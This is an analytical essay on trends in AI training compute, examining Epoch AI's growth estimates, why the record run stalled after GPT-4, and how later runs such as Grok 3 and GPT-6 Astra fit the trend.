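Epoch AI suggests another possible cause, though it is not confident in this explanation and did not test it. Before about 2018, experiments used little compute compared with what was available, so developers could scale up quickly once they saw that bigger models worked better. Training runs above about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build.

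The evidence for the slowdown itself is weaker than it looks from the BIC scores. BIC treats each model's distance from the line as independent, but models from the same company or trained on the same generation of chips tend to be large or small together. Epoch AI also fitted the line to nine-tenths of the models and used it to predict the other tenth. Without the AlphaGo programs, adding a kink reduced the average squared error of these predictions only from 0.53 to 0.51. There was no clear break among notable models as a whole, where the kinked line beat the straight one in only 42% of bootstrap samples.

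### Short windows and small samples

Readers often most want to know how fast compute has grown since the previous update, but that is also the hardest growth rate to estimate. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI found that training compute grew 4.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. Compute would double every 20 months at the low end and every 3.4 months at the high end, so the data fit either a sharp slowdown or a sharp acceleration.

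For n models spread evenly over T years, the standard error of the slope is about

s × √12 / (T × √n),

where s is the typical distance of a model from the line. Halving the window halves T, and it also roughly halves the number of models, so the error grows by a factor of about 2.8. The window from 2022 to 2024 was less than a sixth as long as the full period. On a logarithmic scale its interval was about nine times as wide.

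Choosing only well-known models causes a similar problem. A line through OpenAI's five flagship GPT models gives growth of 10.9x a year, with an interval of 4.0x to 62.6x. The interval is wide partly because, with only five models, each one is missing from about a third of bootstrap samples, and the first and last models have the most influence on the slope. Epoch AI adds that growth in this series slowed over time, so a single rate describes it poorly.

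The first widely quoted estimate had this weakness. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 post better known as "AI and Compute", reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold a year. OpenAI based the trend on 15 systems, which it had picked partly because they used a lot of compute for their time. The first was AlexNet, an image-recognition model from September 2012, and the last was AlphaGo Zero, which used 300,000 times as much compute. That increase is about 18 doublings in 61 months, so those two models alone imply a doubling every 3.4 months.

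OpenAI had described the period reasonably well. Sevilla and colleagues later fitted 31 models from the same years and got a doubling time of 3.7 months. But the trend did not last. *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* counted less than one doubling in the largest runs between 2018 and 2021, when OpenAI's rate would have produced about ten. If the largest run had grown tenfold every year since AlphaGo Zero, it would have reached about 10^32 FLOP by September 2026, more than 100,000 times the estimate for Astra.

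Sevilla and colleagues explained the conflict by dividing the models into two groups. From 2010 to 2022, compute for most models doubled every 5.7 months. In late 2015 a few companies began training models 10 to 100 times larger, and compute for these grew more slowly, doubling about every 10 months, or 2.3x a year. A small sample that mixed the two groups would show very fast growth while the large models were appearing, then almost no growth. The researchers acknowledged that the slower trend, which rested on 16 models, might be noise, and Epoch AI has since stopped dividing models this way.

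They also warned against fitting a line to record-setting runs alone, because a few unusually expensive projects can dominate the fit. Their own fit to seven such models from 2016 to 2022 gave a doubling time of 8.5 months, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 19.3 months. When they removed the two AlphaGo programs, later models no longer had to beat them to count as records, so the sample grew to nine and the doubling time fell to 7.5 months.

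Even a long window with a narrow interval can mislead as a forecast. If Epoch AI had stopped its data at June 2020, it would have found growth of 3.2x a year for notable models (interval 2.7x to 3.8x) and 6.9x for frontier models (5.9x to 8.0x). With four more years of data, the rates were 4.1x and 5.3x, both outside the earlier intervals. The bootstrap intervals reflected uncertainty in the fit up to June 2020 and did not account for later changes in the growth rate.

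### Estimates since 2024

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute has grown 5x a year since 2020 for language models that were among the five largest at release. The 90% interval is 4x to 6x, about half as wide on a logarithmic scale as the one Epoch AI gave for top language models in 2024. More data helped narrow it. The earlier fit also had to estimate when the trend changed, which probably added to its uncertainty. The remaining range still matters for planning, because three more years of growth would multiply compute by 64 at the low end and by 216 at the high end.

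Epoch AI's 2025 draft *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* fitted a line to this group, using 42 models released since 2020, and estimated growth of 4.8x a year, with an interval of 4.1x to 5.6x. The line accounted for 91% of the variation in the logarithm of compute, largely because compute grew so much over the period. If the models were spread evenly over that period, they would still typically be about a factor of two above or below the line.

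For notable models of all kinds, Epoch AI now gives 4.4x a year since 2010, slightly above its 2024 figure.

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) fits a line through twelve models, from AlexNet to an estimated 2026 run of 3×10^26 FLOP, and gives a lower estimate of 3.5x growth a year. Sharma warns that this slope depends heavily on which models are in the sample. Removing BERT-Large, a language model that used far less compute than the trend would predict, raises the result to about 4.2x, and joining only the first and last models would give nearly 5x. The 2026 figure is also about a third of the estimate for Astra. Epoch AI's larger sample and explicit selection rule make its 5x the better estimate for leading language models, and Sharma's result is weak evidence that growth has slowed.

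### More chips, longer runs and faster hardware

Taking logarithms turns the hardware formula for training compute (chips × peak speed × utilisation × training time) into a sum. An analyst can therefore fit a separate line to the logarithm of each part, and the slopes should add up to the slope for compute. Equivalently, the yearly growth factors of the parts should multiply to give the yearly growth factor of compute.

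Epoch AI did this for frontier models released since 2018. Each share below is the logarithm of one growth factor divided by the sum of all three logarithms.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | about 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | about 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | about 27% |

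These rates multiply to about 3.6x a year, less than the 4.2x that Epoch AI found by fitting compute directly. The main reason is missing data, since a developer may reveal how many chips it used but not how long the run took. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3x a year. Utilisation may also have added a little. Epoch AI found that it grew 1.1x a year in the 22 models with estimates, but left this out of the main analysis because the sample was so small.

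The ranking of the three factors is less certain than it looks in the table, because the intervals for chips and run length overlap. In the top five models, more chips accounted for 48% of growth rather than 40%. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raised the rate for chip speed to 1.6x.

More chips and faster chips together imply that the computing power behind a leading run grew about 2.4x a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which tracks the machines rather than the models, found a similar rate. The performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, or grew 2.5x a year. Training compute grew faster, at 4–5x a year, because developers also ran the machines for longer.

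More chips and longer runs both raise the cost of training. Together they increase total chip time by about 2.6x a year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown at a similar rate, 2.4x a year since 2016. Epoch AI now puts the growth in training costs at 3.5x a year. Since compute grows 5x a year, a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much training compute each year as it did the year before.

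Of the factors that increase training compute, run length is the most likely to stop growing. Epoch AI estimates that training runs for leading language models have become 1.4x longer each year since 2020. Chips and training methods keep improving, so a developer that commits to a very long run may do worse than one that starts later with better tools. Epoch AI therefore calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile. It expects the trend to reach this limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If run length then stayed constant and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x. To stay at 5x, developers would have to expand their clusters faster or spread each run over several sites.

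## How both descriptions can be true

From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2024, the record for training compute grew by at most about 1.6x a year, while the fitted trend for leading models was 4–5x a year. Both figures were roughly right. A line fitted to many years of data barely moves when growth stops for a year or two, and most of the models it was fitted to were still getting bigger. Much of the remaining difference comes from the choice of start and end dates.

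### Long fits react slowly

An invented series has 15 models, one a year from t = 0 to t = 14. Compute grows 4.5x a year for twelve years and then stays level for two. Measuring height in years of growth on a log scale makes one unit equal to log₁₀ 4.5 = 0.653. The heights then rise by 1 each year from 0 to 12, and the last two points stay at 12.

The average date is t̄ = 7, and the squared distances from it add up to 280. If growth had continued, the top of the least-squares formula would also have come to 280, for a slope of exactly one unit a year. But the last two points are 1 and 2 units too low, and they lie 6 and 7 years from the average date. The top therefore falls by 6 × 1 + 7 × 2 = 20:

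b = (260 / 280) × 0.653 = 0.607, and 10^0.607 ≈ 4.0.

Two years of no growth would lower the fitted rate only from 4.5x to 4.0x a year. Epoch AI's 90% interval for notable models since 2010 is 3.7x to 4.6x, which includes both rates, so an analyst working with real data could easily miss the change. Even after four flat years the fitted rate would be 3.5x, and after six, 3.0x.

The stall is much easier to see at the end of the line. In the final year of this example, the line is about seven times higher than the last model. Comparing the line with the newest large models therefore gives an earlier warning than watching the line's slope.

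Flat years lower the fitted growth rate more quickly when the fit covers fewer years. If the series had only three years of growth before the two flat ones, the same calculation would give 2.6x a year, and after only one flat year it would give 3.3x. This example is closer to a trend line that starts in 2020. Yet when Epoch AI fitted the top ten language models from mid-2020 to May 2024, a period ending more than a year after GPT-4 came out, it got 5.0x a year. The interval around that estimate was wide, but the fit's slow response to flat years is a poor explanation on its own for such a high rate.

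### Followers catch up

The trend line kept rising because other developers were catching up with GPT-4. In March 2023 GPT-4 was the only released model known to have used more than 10^25 FLOP. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 such models. Of the 25 with numerical estimates, all but Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 fall between 1.0×10^25 and 6.4×10^25 FLOP, within a small multiple of GPT-4's compute. These models come from a dozen developers, including Nvidia, Huawei, the French company Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

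Rahman and colleagues had seen the same thing at lower levels of compute. Once one model reached a given scale, others followed at an increasing rate. The team counted 21 models above 10^23 FLOP published in 2022 and 42 in 2023.

An invented example with five labs shows how this affects an average. Lab A starts with the most compute and stays at that level, while the other four catch up over two years. Compute is in units of 10^24 FLOP. The average is the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms and converts the result back, because trend lines also use logarithms.

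| Year | Lab A | Labs B and C | Labs D and E | Average | Growth in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 2 each | 1 each | 2.4 | |
| 1 | 20 | 10 each | 5 each | 8.7 | 3.6x |
| 2 | 20 | 20 each | 20 each | 20 | 2.3x |
| 3 | 20 | 20 each | 20 each | 20 | none |

The record is flat throughout, but in the first year the average grows almost as fast as the real trend line. This cannot last, because the average can never exceed the leader. At the start the leader has 20 / 2.4, or about 8.3 times, the average. Catching up can therefore multiply the average by 8.3 in total. At 5x a year, it would use that up in

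log 8.3 / log 5 ≈ 1.3 years.

The real figures are similar. When GPT-4 came out, no other released model is thought to have used more than about 2.6×10^24 FLOP, and the average of the ten largest was at most 3.2×10^24. At the end of 2024, the ten largest models with compute estimates ranged from Gemini Ultra at 5.0×10^25 down to GPT-4 and Mistral Large 2, both at 2.1×10^25, and their average was 3.0×10^25. The average grew at least ninefold in 21 months, or about 3.5x a year, while the record grew 2.4x over the same period.

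Six of those ten estimates are based at least partly on test scores, but even if all six were double the true values, the average would still have grown more than sixfold.

Epoch AI fits its frontier line to the individual models rather than to this average, but followers raise that line too, because each new model must use more compute than the tenth largest to join the group. By the end of 2024, the tenth-largest model had used about as much compute as GPT-4, so a new model needed at least about that much to join.

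By then the record was only about 1.6 times the average, and the average, growing 5x a year, would have reached it in four months. Without a larger run, the fitted trend would soon have begun to flatten too.

Grok 3 widened the gap that other models had to close. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts the models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and finds a historical median of three a year. At the end of 2024, every model above 10^25 FLOP was above that cutoff. After Grok 3, only five to nine of the other 24 models with compute estimates were, depending on the figure used for Grok 3. Epoch AI expected other models to catch up again, with about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027.

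For a while, then, the largest training run was on the trend line while most companies were below it. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) noted that Grok 3 fitted growth of 4.5x a year, but that other companies seemed to have released nothing trained with much more compute than GPT-4, apart from GPT-4.5, which OpenAI was about to retire. Partly for this reason, its guess for future growth was closer to 3.5x a year.

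### Where the line starts

Epoch AI checked its 4–5x estimate by starting from GPT-3, at 3×10^23 FLOP in May 2020, and projecting how large the biggest later models should have been. The first two rows below are Epoch AI's figures, and the others extend the calculation.

| Date | 4x a year predicts | 5x a year predicts | Record at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 (GPT-4) | 1×10^25 | 3×10^25 | 2.1×10^25 |
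| December 2023 (Gemini Ultra) | 4×10^25 | 8×10^25 | 5.0×10^25 |
| End of 2024 | 1.7×10^26 | 4.8×10^26 | 5.0×10^25 |
| February 2025 (Grok 3) | 2×10^26 | 6×10^26 | 3.5×10^26 |
| September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) | 2×10^27 | 8×10^27 | about 9.5×10^26 |

GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra both fall between the two predictions. That is weaker support than it seems, because Epoch AI estimated the growth rates from data that included these two models. The rates it got from earlier models alone, 3.2x and 6.9x a year, would have put the largest model of March 2023 between 8×10^24 and 7×10^25 FLOP.

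Grok 3 is a fairer test because it came out nine months after Epoch AI published the estimate. Over the 23 months between the releases of GPT-4, this time the starting point, and Grok 3, growth of 4x a year gives 3.1×10^26 FLOP, and 5x gives 4.7×10^26. Estimates for Grok 3 run from about 3×10^26, in the 2025 LessWrong post *Slowdown After 2028*, to Epoch AI's original 4.6×10^26. They imply growth of 4.0x to 4.9x a year since GPT-4, so the estimate was about right as a forecast, although it was made in the middle of the flat stretch.

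But the same forecast would have been far too high only weeks earlier. For the end of 2024, projecting forward from GPT-4 gives 2.5×10^26 to 3.8×10^26 FLOP, five to eight times the actual record.

The result also depends on whether one uses release or training dates. When GPT-4's training ended in August 2022, the trend line from GPT-3 had reached only 6×10^24 FLOP at 4x growth a year, or 1×10^25 FLOP at 5x, so GPT-4 used two to three times as much compute as the trend implied. The line reached GPT-4's level in June 2023 at 4x a year, or in January 2023 at 5x. So if one counts the flat stretch from the end of GPT-4's training, the record stayed above the trend for the first five to ten months without growing.

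This comparison uses the release date for GPT-3 but the end of training for GPT-4, which makes GPT-4 look further ahead of the line than it was. GPT-3 must also have finished training before its release. If that gap was seven months, as it was for GPT-4, the two delays would cancel out and GPT-4 would again be on the line.

Compute growth after GPT-4 looks slower when models are dated by when they were trained. If the GPT-4 and Grok 3 training runs ended 28 months apart, compute grew about 3.3x a year between them rather than 4.3x. *Slowdown After 2028*, which also dates models by training, gets a similar rate for the leading training systems, with growth of roughly 12x every two years from 2022 to 2026, or 3.55x a year.

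The last row of the table fits the trend less well. GPT-6 Astra used about half the compute that growth of 4x a year from GPT-3 would predict, and about an eighth of what 5x would predict. From Grok 3 to Astra, the record grew only about 1.9x a year. A larger undisclosed run may explain part of the shortfall, but the 1.3×10^27 FLOP that *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* suggests for Claude Mythos would still be below the 4x prediction.

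Epoch AI still put growth at 5x a year in November 2026, and found that the compute trend among the five largest language models had risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. The compute used in the largest training run rose about 3,000-fold from GPT-3 to Astra. The starting point probably explains some of the gap, since GPT-3 was unusually large for its time and a line through the top five would start below it.

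### Rates measured between records

The simplest way to calculate a growth rate is to divide the compute of one record run by that of an earlier one. But the result depends heavily on whether the period starts or ends with a jump.

GPT-4 came out 11 months after PaLM and was trained with 8.4 times as much compute, a growth rate of about 10x a year. From GPT-4 to the end of 2024, the rate was only 1.6x a year, or 1.4x if the Gemini estimate is wrong and Llama 3.1 was the largest model instead. Someone who took these rates at face value would conclude that growth had collapsed in 2023.

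A perfectly regular series can produce the same contrast. Suppose the record jumps every two years, by just enough to average a growth factor of g a year. Measured from just before one jump to just after the jump n steps later, the period contains n + 1 jumps but only n intervals, and the apparent growth factor is

g^((n + 1)/n).

Measured from just after the first jump to just before the last, the period contains n − 1 jumps, and the apparent growth factor is

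g^((n − 1)/n).

With g = 4.5, the two results over a single two-year interval are 20x a year and no growth. Over three intervals, or six years, they are 7.4x and 2.7x a year. Over twenty years they still differ, at 5.2x and 3.9x a year.

This problem goes away if the measurement starts and ends at the same point in the cycle. The record grew 4.3x a year from just after GPT-4 to just after Grok 3. It grew twentyfold in 23 months, or 4.7x a year, from just before GPT-4, when PaLM held the record, to just before Grok 3. Both rates are close to the fitted trend, although they use the same records that gave 10x and 1.6x.

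Early writing on compute made both errors. OpenAI's estimate of roughly tenfold growth a year used data ending with AlphaGo Zero, just after a jump. In early 2021, the LessWrong post *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* measured the largest runs before the next big jump and concluded that the trend had ended. It calculated that staying on OpenAI's trend line would take about 100 times GPT-3's compute and cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. The post was right that tenfold annual growth was over, but the largest runs continued to grow. OpenAI finished training GPT-4, with about 70 times GPT-3's compute, in August 2022.

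### When a flat stretch should raise doubts

Because the record moves in jumps, some time without growth is normal. A flat stretch is evidence against the trend only if it is too long to be an ordinary gap and the shortfall is too large to be an estimation error. A rough rule for the time to wait, in years, is

T = G + log e / log g,

where G is the longest gap one would consider ordinary, e is the factor by which the record estimate could plausibly be wrong, and g is the growth factor per year in question. The second term is the time the trend would need to grow by the size of the error.

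Two years is a reasonable value for G. The nine intervals between successive records since AlphaGo Master have a median of 11 months, but several of the steps were small, and the large step from GPT-4 to Grok 3 took 23 months. It also matches the two-year spacing of training systems in *Slowdown After 2028*. For e, a factor of 3 is what Epoch AI means by a "confident" estimate, and it slightly exceeds the error in either direction in Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4. With g = 4.5,

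T = 2 + log 3 / log 4.5 ≈ 2.7 years, or 33 months.

The growth rate makes little difference, because the wait is 32 to 34 months for any rate from 4x to 5x a year. The quality of the estimate matters more. If the record holder had published its model size and data, e would be close to 1 and two years would be enough. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 10, the wait would be three and a half years.

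A flat stretch should count as over only when a new record beats the old one by more than the same margin of likely error, here a factor of 3. Grok 4 falls short of that, with an estimated 1.4 times the compute of Grok 3. Epoch AI says its figures for Grok 4 rely largely on public statements from xAI that are often vague.

By this rule, the flat stretch after GPT-4 was never long enough to reject growth of 4–5x a year. It lasted 23 months by release date and about 28 by training date. Rejecting growth of tenfold a year takes about 30 months, and the flat stretch after AlphaGo Zero reached that length in April 2020. GPT-3 came out the next month with perhaps 1.5 times AlphaGo Zero's compute, too little to end the flat stretch, and no model clearly exceeded AlphaGo Zero until October 2021. Growth has not returned to tenfold a year since. The rule is therefore right in both cases, but this is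 only modest support for it, because one of them helped to set the value of G.

Failing the test would mean that the assumed growth rate was too high, but not that growth had ended. The years after AlphaGo Zero are an example.

Doubt can be reasonable sooner if the followers have stopped as well. At the end of 2024 the ten largest models were already close together, and a few more months without a larger run would have left almost nothing to raise the fitted line. It would then have made sense to question the trend during 2025, before the 33 months after GPT-4 ended in December.

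Astra used an estimated 2.7 times the compute of Grok 3, just short of the factor of 3 needed to clearly beat it. No other known run had done so by December 2026, 22 months after Grok 3's release. The slow growth since Grok 3 is a reason to watch the trend closely, but the record alone would not be enough to reject growth of 4–5x a year until about November 2027.

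## Why the largest run stood still

A shortage of new AI chips did not cause the record to stall. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total AI chip computing capacity has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022. At that rate, capacity grew eightfold between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the end of 2024, while the compute used in the largest training run grew 2.4x at most.

There are four common explanations for why developers did not put more of this capacity into a single run. They may have had no cluster large enough, or they may have wanted smaller models that cost less to serve. Larger runs may have given poor results. Or the compute may have been more useful for experiments and post-training.

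### Where the chips went

Adding up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of chip sales gives a rough measure of the supply. The totals below are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. For example, the 25,000 A100s that reportedly trained GPT-4 had about as much computing power as 7,900 H100s.

| Date | AI chips sold since January 2022 (H100-equivalents) | GPT-4's cluster as a share of these | Record run (FLOP) |
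|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 0.28 million | 2.8% | 2.1×10^25 (GPT-4, not yet released) |
| End of 2023 | 1.6 million | 0.5% | 5.0×10^25 |
| Mid-2024 | 3.6 million | 0.2% | 5.0×10^25 |

These totals exaggerate the growth, because they omit chips sold before 2022 and include Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024. Without those three companies, the mid-2024 total would still be 3.1 million. Supply also grew unusually fast during the flat stretch. Epoch AI found that the capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, but only about 2.5-fold a year from 2024 on.

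Most of this hardware could not have gone into one run, because many companies bought the chips and needed them for other work, including serving users. Supply also grew more slowly than the 4–5x trend in training compute, so staying on the trend would have required longer runs or a growing share of the world's chips. Even so, a cluster with ten times the power of GPT-4's would have taken only about 2% of the chips sold by mid-2024.

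### Waiting for larger clusters

GPT-4's run took about three months, so ten times the compute on the same machines would have taken two and a half years. A much larger run needed a much larger cluster. In December 2024 Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, argued in *What o3 Becomes by 2028* that no such cluster existed for most of the flat stretch. He thought the largest training cluster until 2024 probably had about 30,000 H100s, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in four months at 40% utilisation. Other developers also lacked experience with training at GPT-4's scale and could not buy it immediately.

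The sales figures support this for 2023. Nvidia began shipping H100s in the third quarter of 2022 and had sold only about 95,000 in total by the end of March 2023, so nobody could have had a cluster of 100,000 when GPT-4 came out. Nvidia sold about 830,000 more during the rest of 2023, but a buyer still had to find a site and enough electricity. Nesov estimated that a 100,000-chip system would cost $5 billion and need 150 megawatts.

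If clusters were the limit, the record should have jumped soon after larger ones appeared, and by roughly as much as the clusters had grown. Systems of about 100,000 H100s appeared in 2024 at xAI, Microsoft and Meta. Such a system is about 14 times as fast as the one that trained GPT-4, based on the figures in *Slowdown After 2028*. Grok 3, which xAI trained on one of them, used about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4. Two months before Grok 3's release, Nesov predicted that models trained on the new clusters would use 2×10^26 to 6×10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 are both in that range.

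GPT-4.5 may belong there too, although Epoch AI's estimate of 6.4×10^25 FLOP would make it a small run for such hardware. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. At 40% utilisation, that is 1.2×10^26 to 5.6×10^26 FLOP, two to nine times the other estimate.

Epoch AI considers its evidence on GPT-4.5's cluster and the length of its training run stronger than its evidence on the FLOP. If the hardware figures are right, the run was roughly as large as Grok 3's, and possibly larger. The flat stretch would then have ended around September 2024 by training date, 25 months after OpenAI finished training GPT-4.

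The lack of clusters doesn't fully explain why the largest run stood still. A cluster of 30,000 H100s would have allowed about five times GPT-4's compute, but by Epoch AI's figures, no model released before 2025 used more than half of that. Either Nesov's guess about the largest cluster was too high, or developers had reasons not to use all their hardware.

### Smaller models that cost less to serve

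One such reason was the cost of answering users. A smaller model needs fewer operations per token, so each reply costs less. Erdil (2024) estimated in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that leading models had shrunk about tenfold since GPT-4. GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters. Erdil put GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, at around 200 billion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at around 400 billion.

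Erdil inferred these sizes from speed and price. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4 and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o generated 100 to 150 tokens a second, compared with about 55 at most for GPT-4 Turbo, the version in between. The estimate for GPT-4o could easily be off by a factor of two, but even then GPT-4o would be far smaller than GPT-4.

Erdil gives several causes, beginning with the surge in demand after ChatGPT and GPT-4. A developer with many users can save money overall by overtraining, which means training a smaller model on far more data than the scaling laws recommend. It can also use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Reasoning models made cheap tokens even more valuable because they write long chains of intermediate text before answering. Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that earlier models had been too large for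 their data also favored smaller models.

But a smaller model does not have to use less training compute, because in the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, more data can make up for fewer parameters. Erdil gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 70B, which took far more compute to train than Llama 2 70B, a model of the same size.

Serving costs could hold down training compute only if developers also ran short of useful data. According to *What o3 Becomes by 2028*, the largest training sets with a disclosed size at the time had 15 and 18 trillion tokens. A model that uses 200 billion parameters on every token and trains on 18 trillion tokens needs

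6 × (2×10^11) × (1.8×10^13) ≈ 2.2×10^25 FLOP,

which is almost exactly GPT-4's compute. A mixture-of-experts model of the same total size would need less. This is not a firm ceiling, because experiments that Nesov cites found little harm in repeating data up to five times, which would allow about 10^26 FLOP. It does suggest why a developer that had settled on a model of this size might have stopped near GPT-4's level.

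Memory set another limit. To serve a large model efficiently, a developer has to fit it into the memory of a group of closely linked chips. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* puts that memory at 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes for Nvidia's older systems. At one byte per parameter, GPT-4 would need 1.8 terabytes. Nvidia's newer racks hold 14 to 20 terabytes, while Google's comparable systems hold 8 and Amazon's hold 6. Nesov expected OpenAI to have enough of the new racks in 2026 to catch up with its rivals' model sizes for a while.

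This explains the size of the models on sale better than it explains the absence of a larger run. Erdil suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic had distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models. If so, larger runs may have taken place, and serving costs only kept the resulting models off the market.

### Reports that larger runs had disappointed

Late in 2024, employees of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic told reporters that their next models were falling short. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected these accounts. OpenAI's Orion was about as good as GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training, but the finished model improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google's next Gemini was improving more slowly than expected despite more data and compute, and Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus.

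The article pointed to a shortage of good new text. OpenAI had tried to fill the gap with synthetic data, but employees said this made Orion too similar to earlier models. The companies' leaders denied there was a general problem. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that "There is no wall", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic saw no evidence that progress was levelling off. Both had a commercial interest in that view, while the employees were anonymous and knew only their own companies' models.

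The dates rule this out as an explanation for 2023. The disappointing models were attempts at larger runs, and companies would hardly have made them if they had already given up on scale. Poor results could still have lengthened the flat stretch by leading companies to delay or withhold models that would have raised the public record.

It is also unclear whether the results were worse than people should have expected. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5. GPT-4 had used about 68 times as much compute as GPT-3, but GPT-4.5 used only 3 times as much as GPT-4 on Epoch AI's usual estimate, or 27 times at the top of the hardware range. With the exponent of 0.120 fitted to OpenAI's GPT-4 experiments, a 68-fold increase removes 40% of the loss above the floor, a 27-fold increase removes 33%, and a threefold increase removes 12%. So even if the scaling laws held, the gain was likely to be smaller than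 the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. When a reader asked about the reports, Nesov similarly answered that developers had probably scaled up only two to four times from their previous models.

OpenAI's chart of pretraining loss counts against the idea that larger runs had stopped working. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4.5 scored about as well as GPT-5.5, which came out 14 months later, while GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4. Raschka (2026) concludes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining kept working but most of the attention had moved to reinforcement learning. Raschka would still like to see loss plotted against training compute. Without that plot, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-4.5 improved as much as its compute should have allowed.

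### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI could have afforded larger final runs than it made. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. Final runs also took a minority of R&D compute spending at two much smaller Chinese companies, 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai.

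At $2 per H100-hour, $5 billion buys 2.5 billion hours. At 40% utilisation, those hours would provide about 3.6×10^27 FLOP, ten times the estimate for Grok 3. OpenAI could not have put all of this into one run, because the chips were not all in one cluster and experiments use them less efficiently. Even so, the company had a lot of room to choose how much compute to give its largest run.

OpenAI's choice is clearest in GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's because OpenAI had found a way to improve its models with less compute. Until about September 2024, most language models had received 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. Then developers worked out how to train models to reason at length before answering, mainly through reinforcement learning. Tripling post-training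 compute now helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and it required far less additional compute because post-training was still so small.

Epoch AI estimates that with these methods a developer could cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. Its example is a model that would have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, but could now need only $20 million and $2 million. The exact saving is uncertain and varies between benchmarks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a real example, in which GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

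OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and the experimental compute. In reinforcement learning, a model works through many practice tasks, and a larger model takes longer and costs more to run on each one. Developers also have to design the tasks and collect good data. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since November 2023. So OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. Lower serving costs may also have influenced the choice, but Epoch AI is unsure how much, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

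A run on the scale that GPT-5's name implied would also have tied up much of OpenAI's hardware. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that the company had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them, probably more. That could have meant committing about half its chips to the run for three months, an idea he called "pretty irresponsible". By one estimate, OpenAI was using 44% of its compute to serve users at the time.

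Although GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute once experiments are included. OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to reach about $9 billion in 2025, up from $5 billion in 2024. Both figures are uncertain because they rest on press reports of OpenAI's projections, and the 2024 figure also depends on an assumption about how the company spread some of its research costs over several years.

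In September 2025 Epoch AI also argued that this could not last long. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months. After that, tripling it again would take nearly as much compute as tripling the whole run. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI to return to larger runs and to train GPT-6 with more compute than GPT-4.5.

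### What the later runs show

That forecast was right. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5, codenamed Spud. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* describes it as a new start for the company's pretraining. GPT-6 Astra followed in September with an estimated 9.5×10^26 FLOP, more than even the top of the hardware range for GPT-4.5. Astra came close to 10^27 FLOP a few months before 2027, the earliest that You had expected a run of that size.

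The later record most weakens the claim that larger pretraining had stopped being worthwhile, since a company that believed this would not have carried out its largest run to date in 2026. A milder version remains plausible, in which OpenAI wanted larger runs but had trouble making them work. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem with Spud and then used its spare compute for several larger runs in quick succession. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud as two years of research coming together. The timing also fits, since Cotra, Denain and Cunningham date the faster fall in OpenAI's loss to February 2026, shortly before Spud's release.

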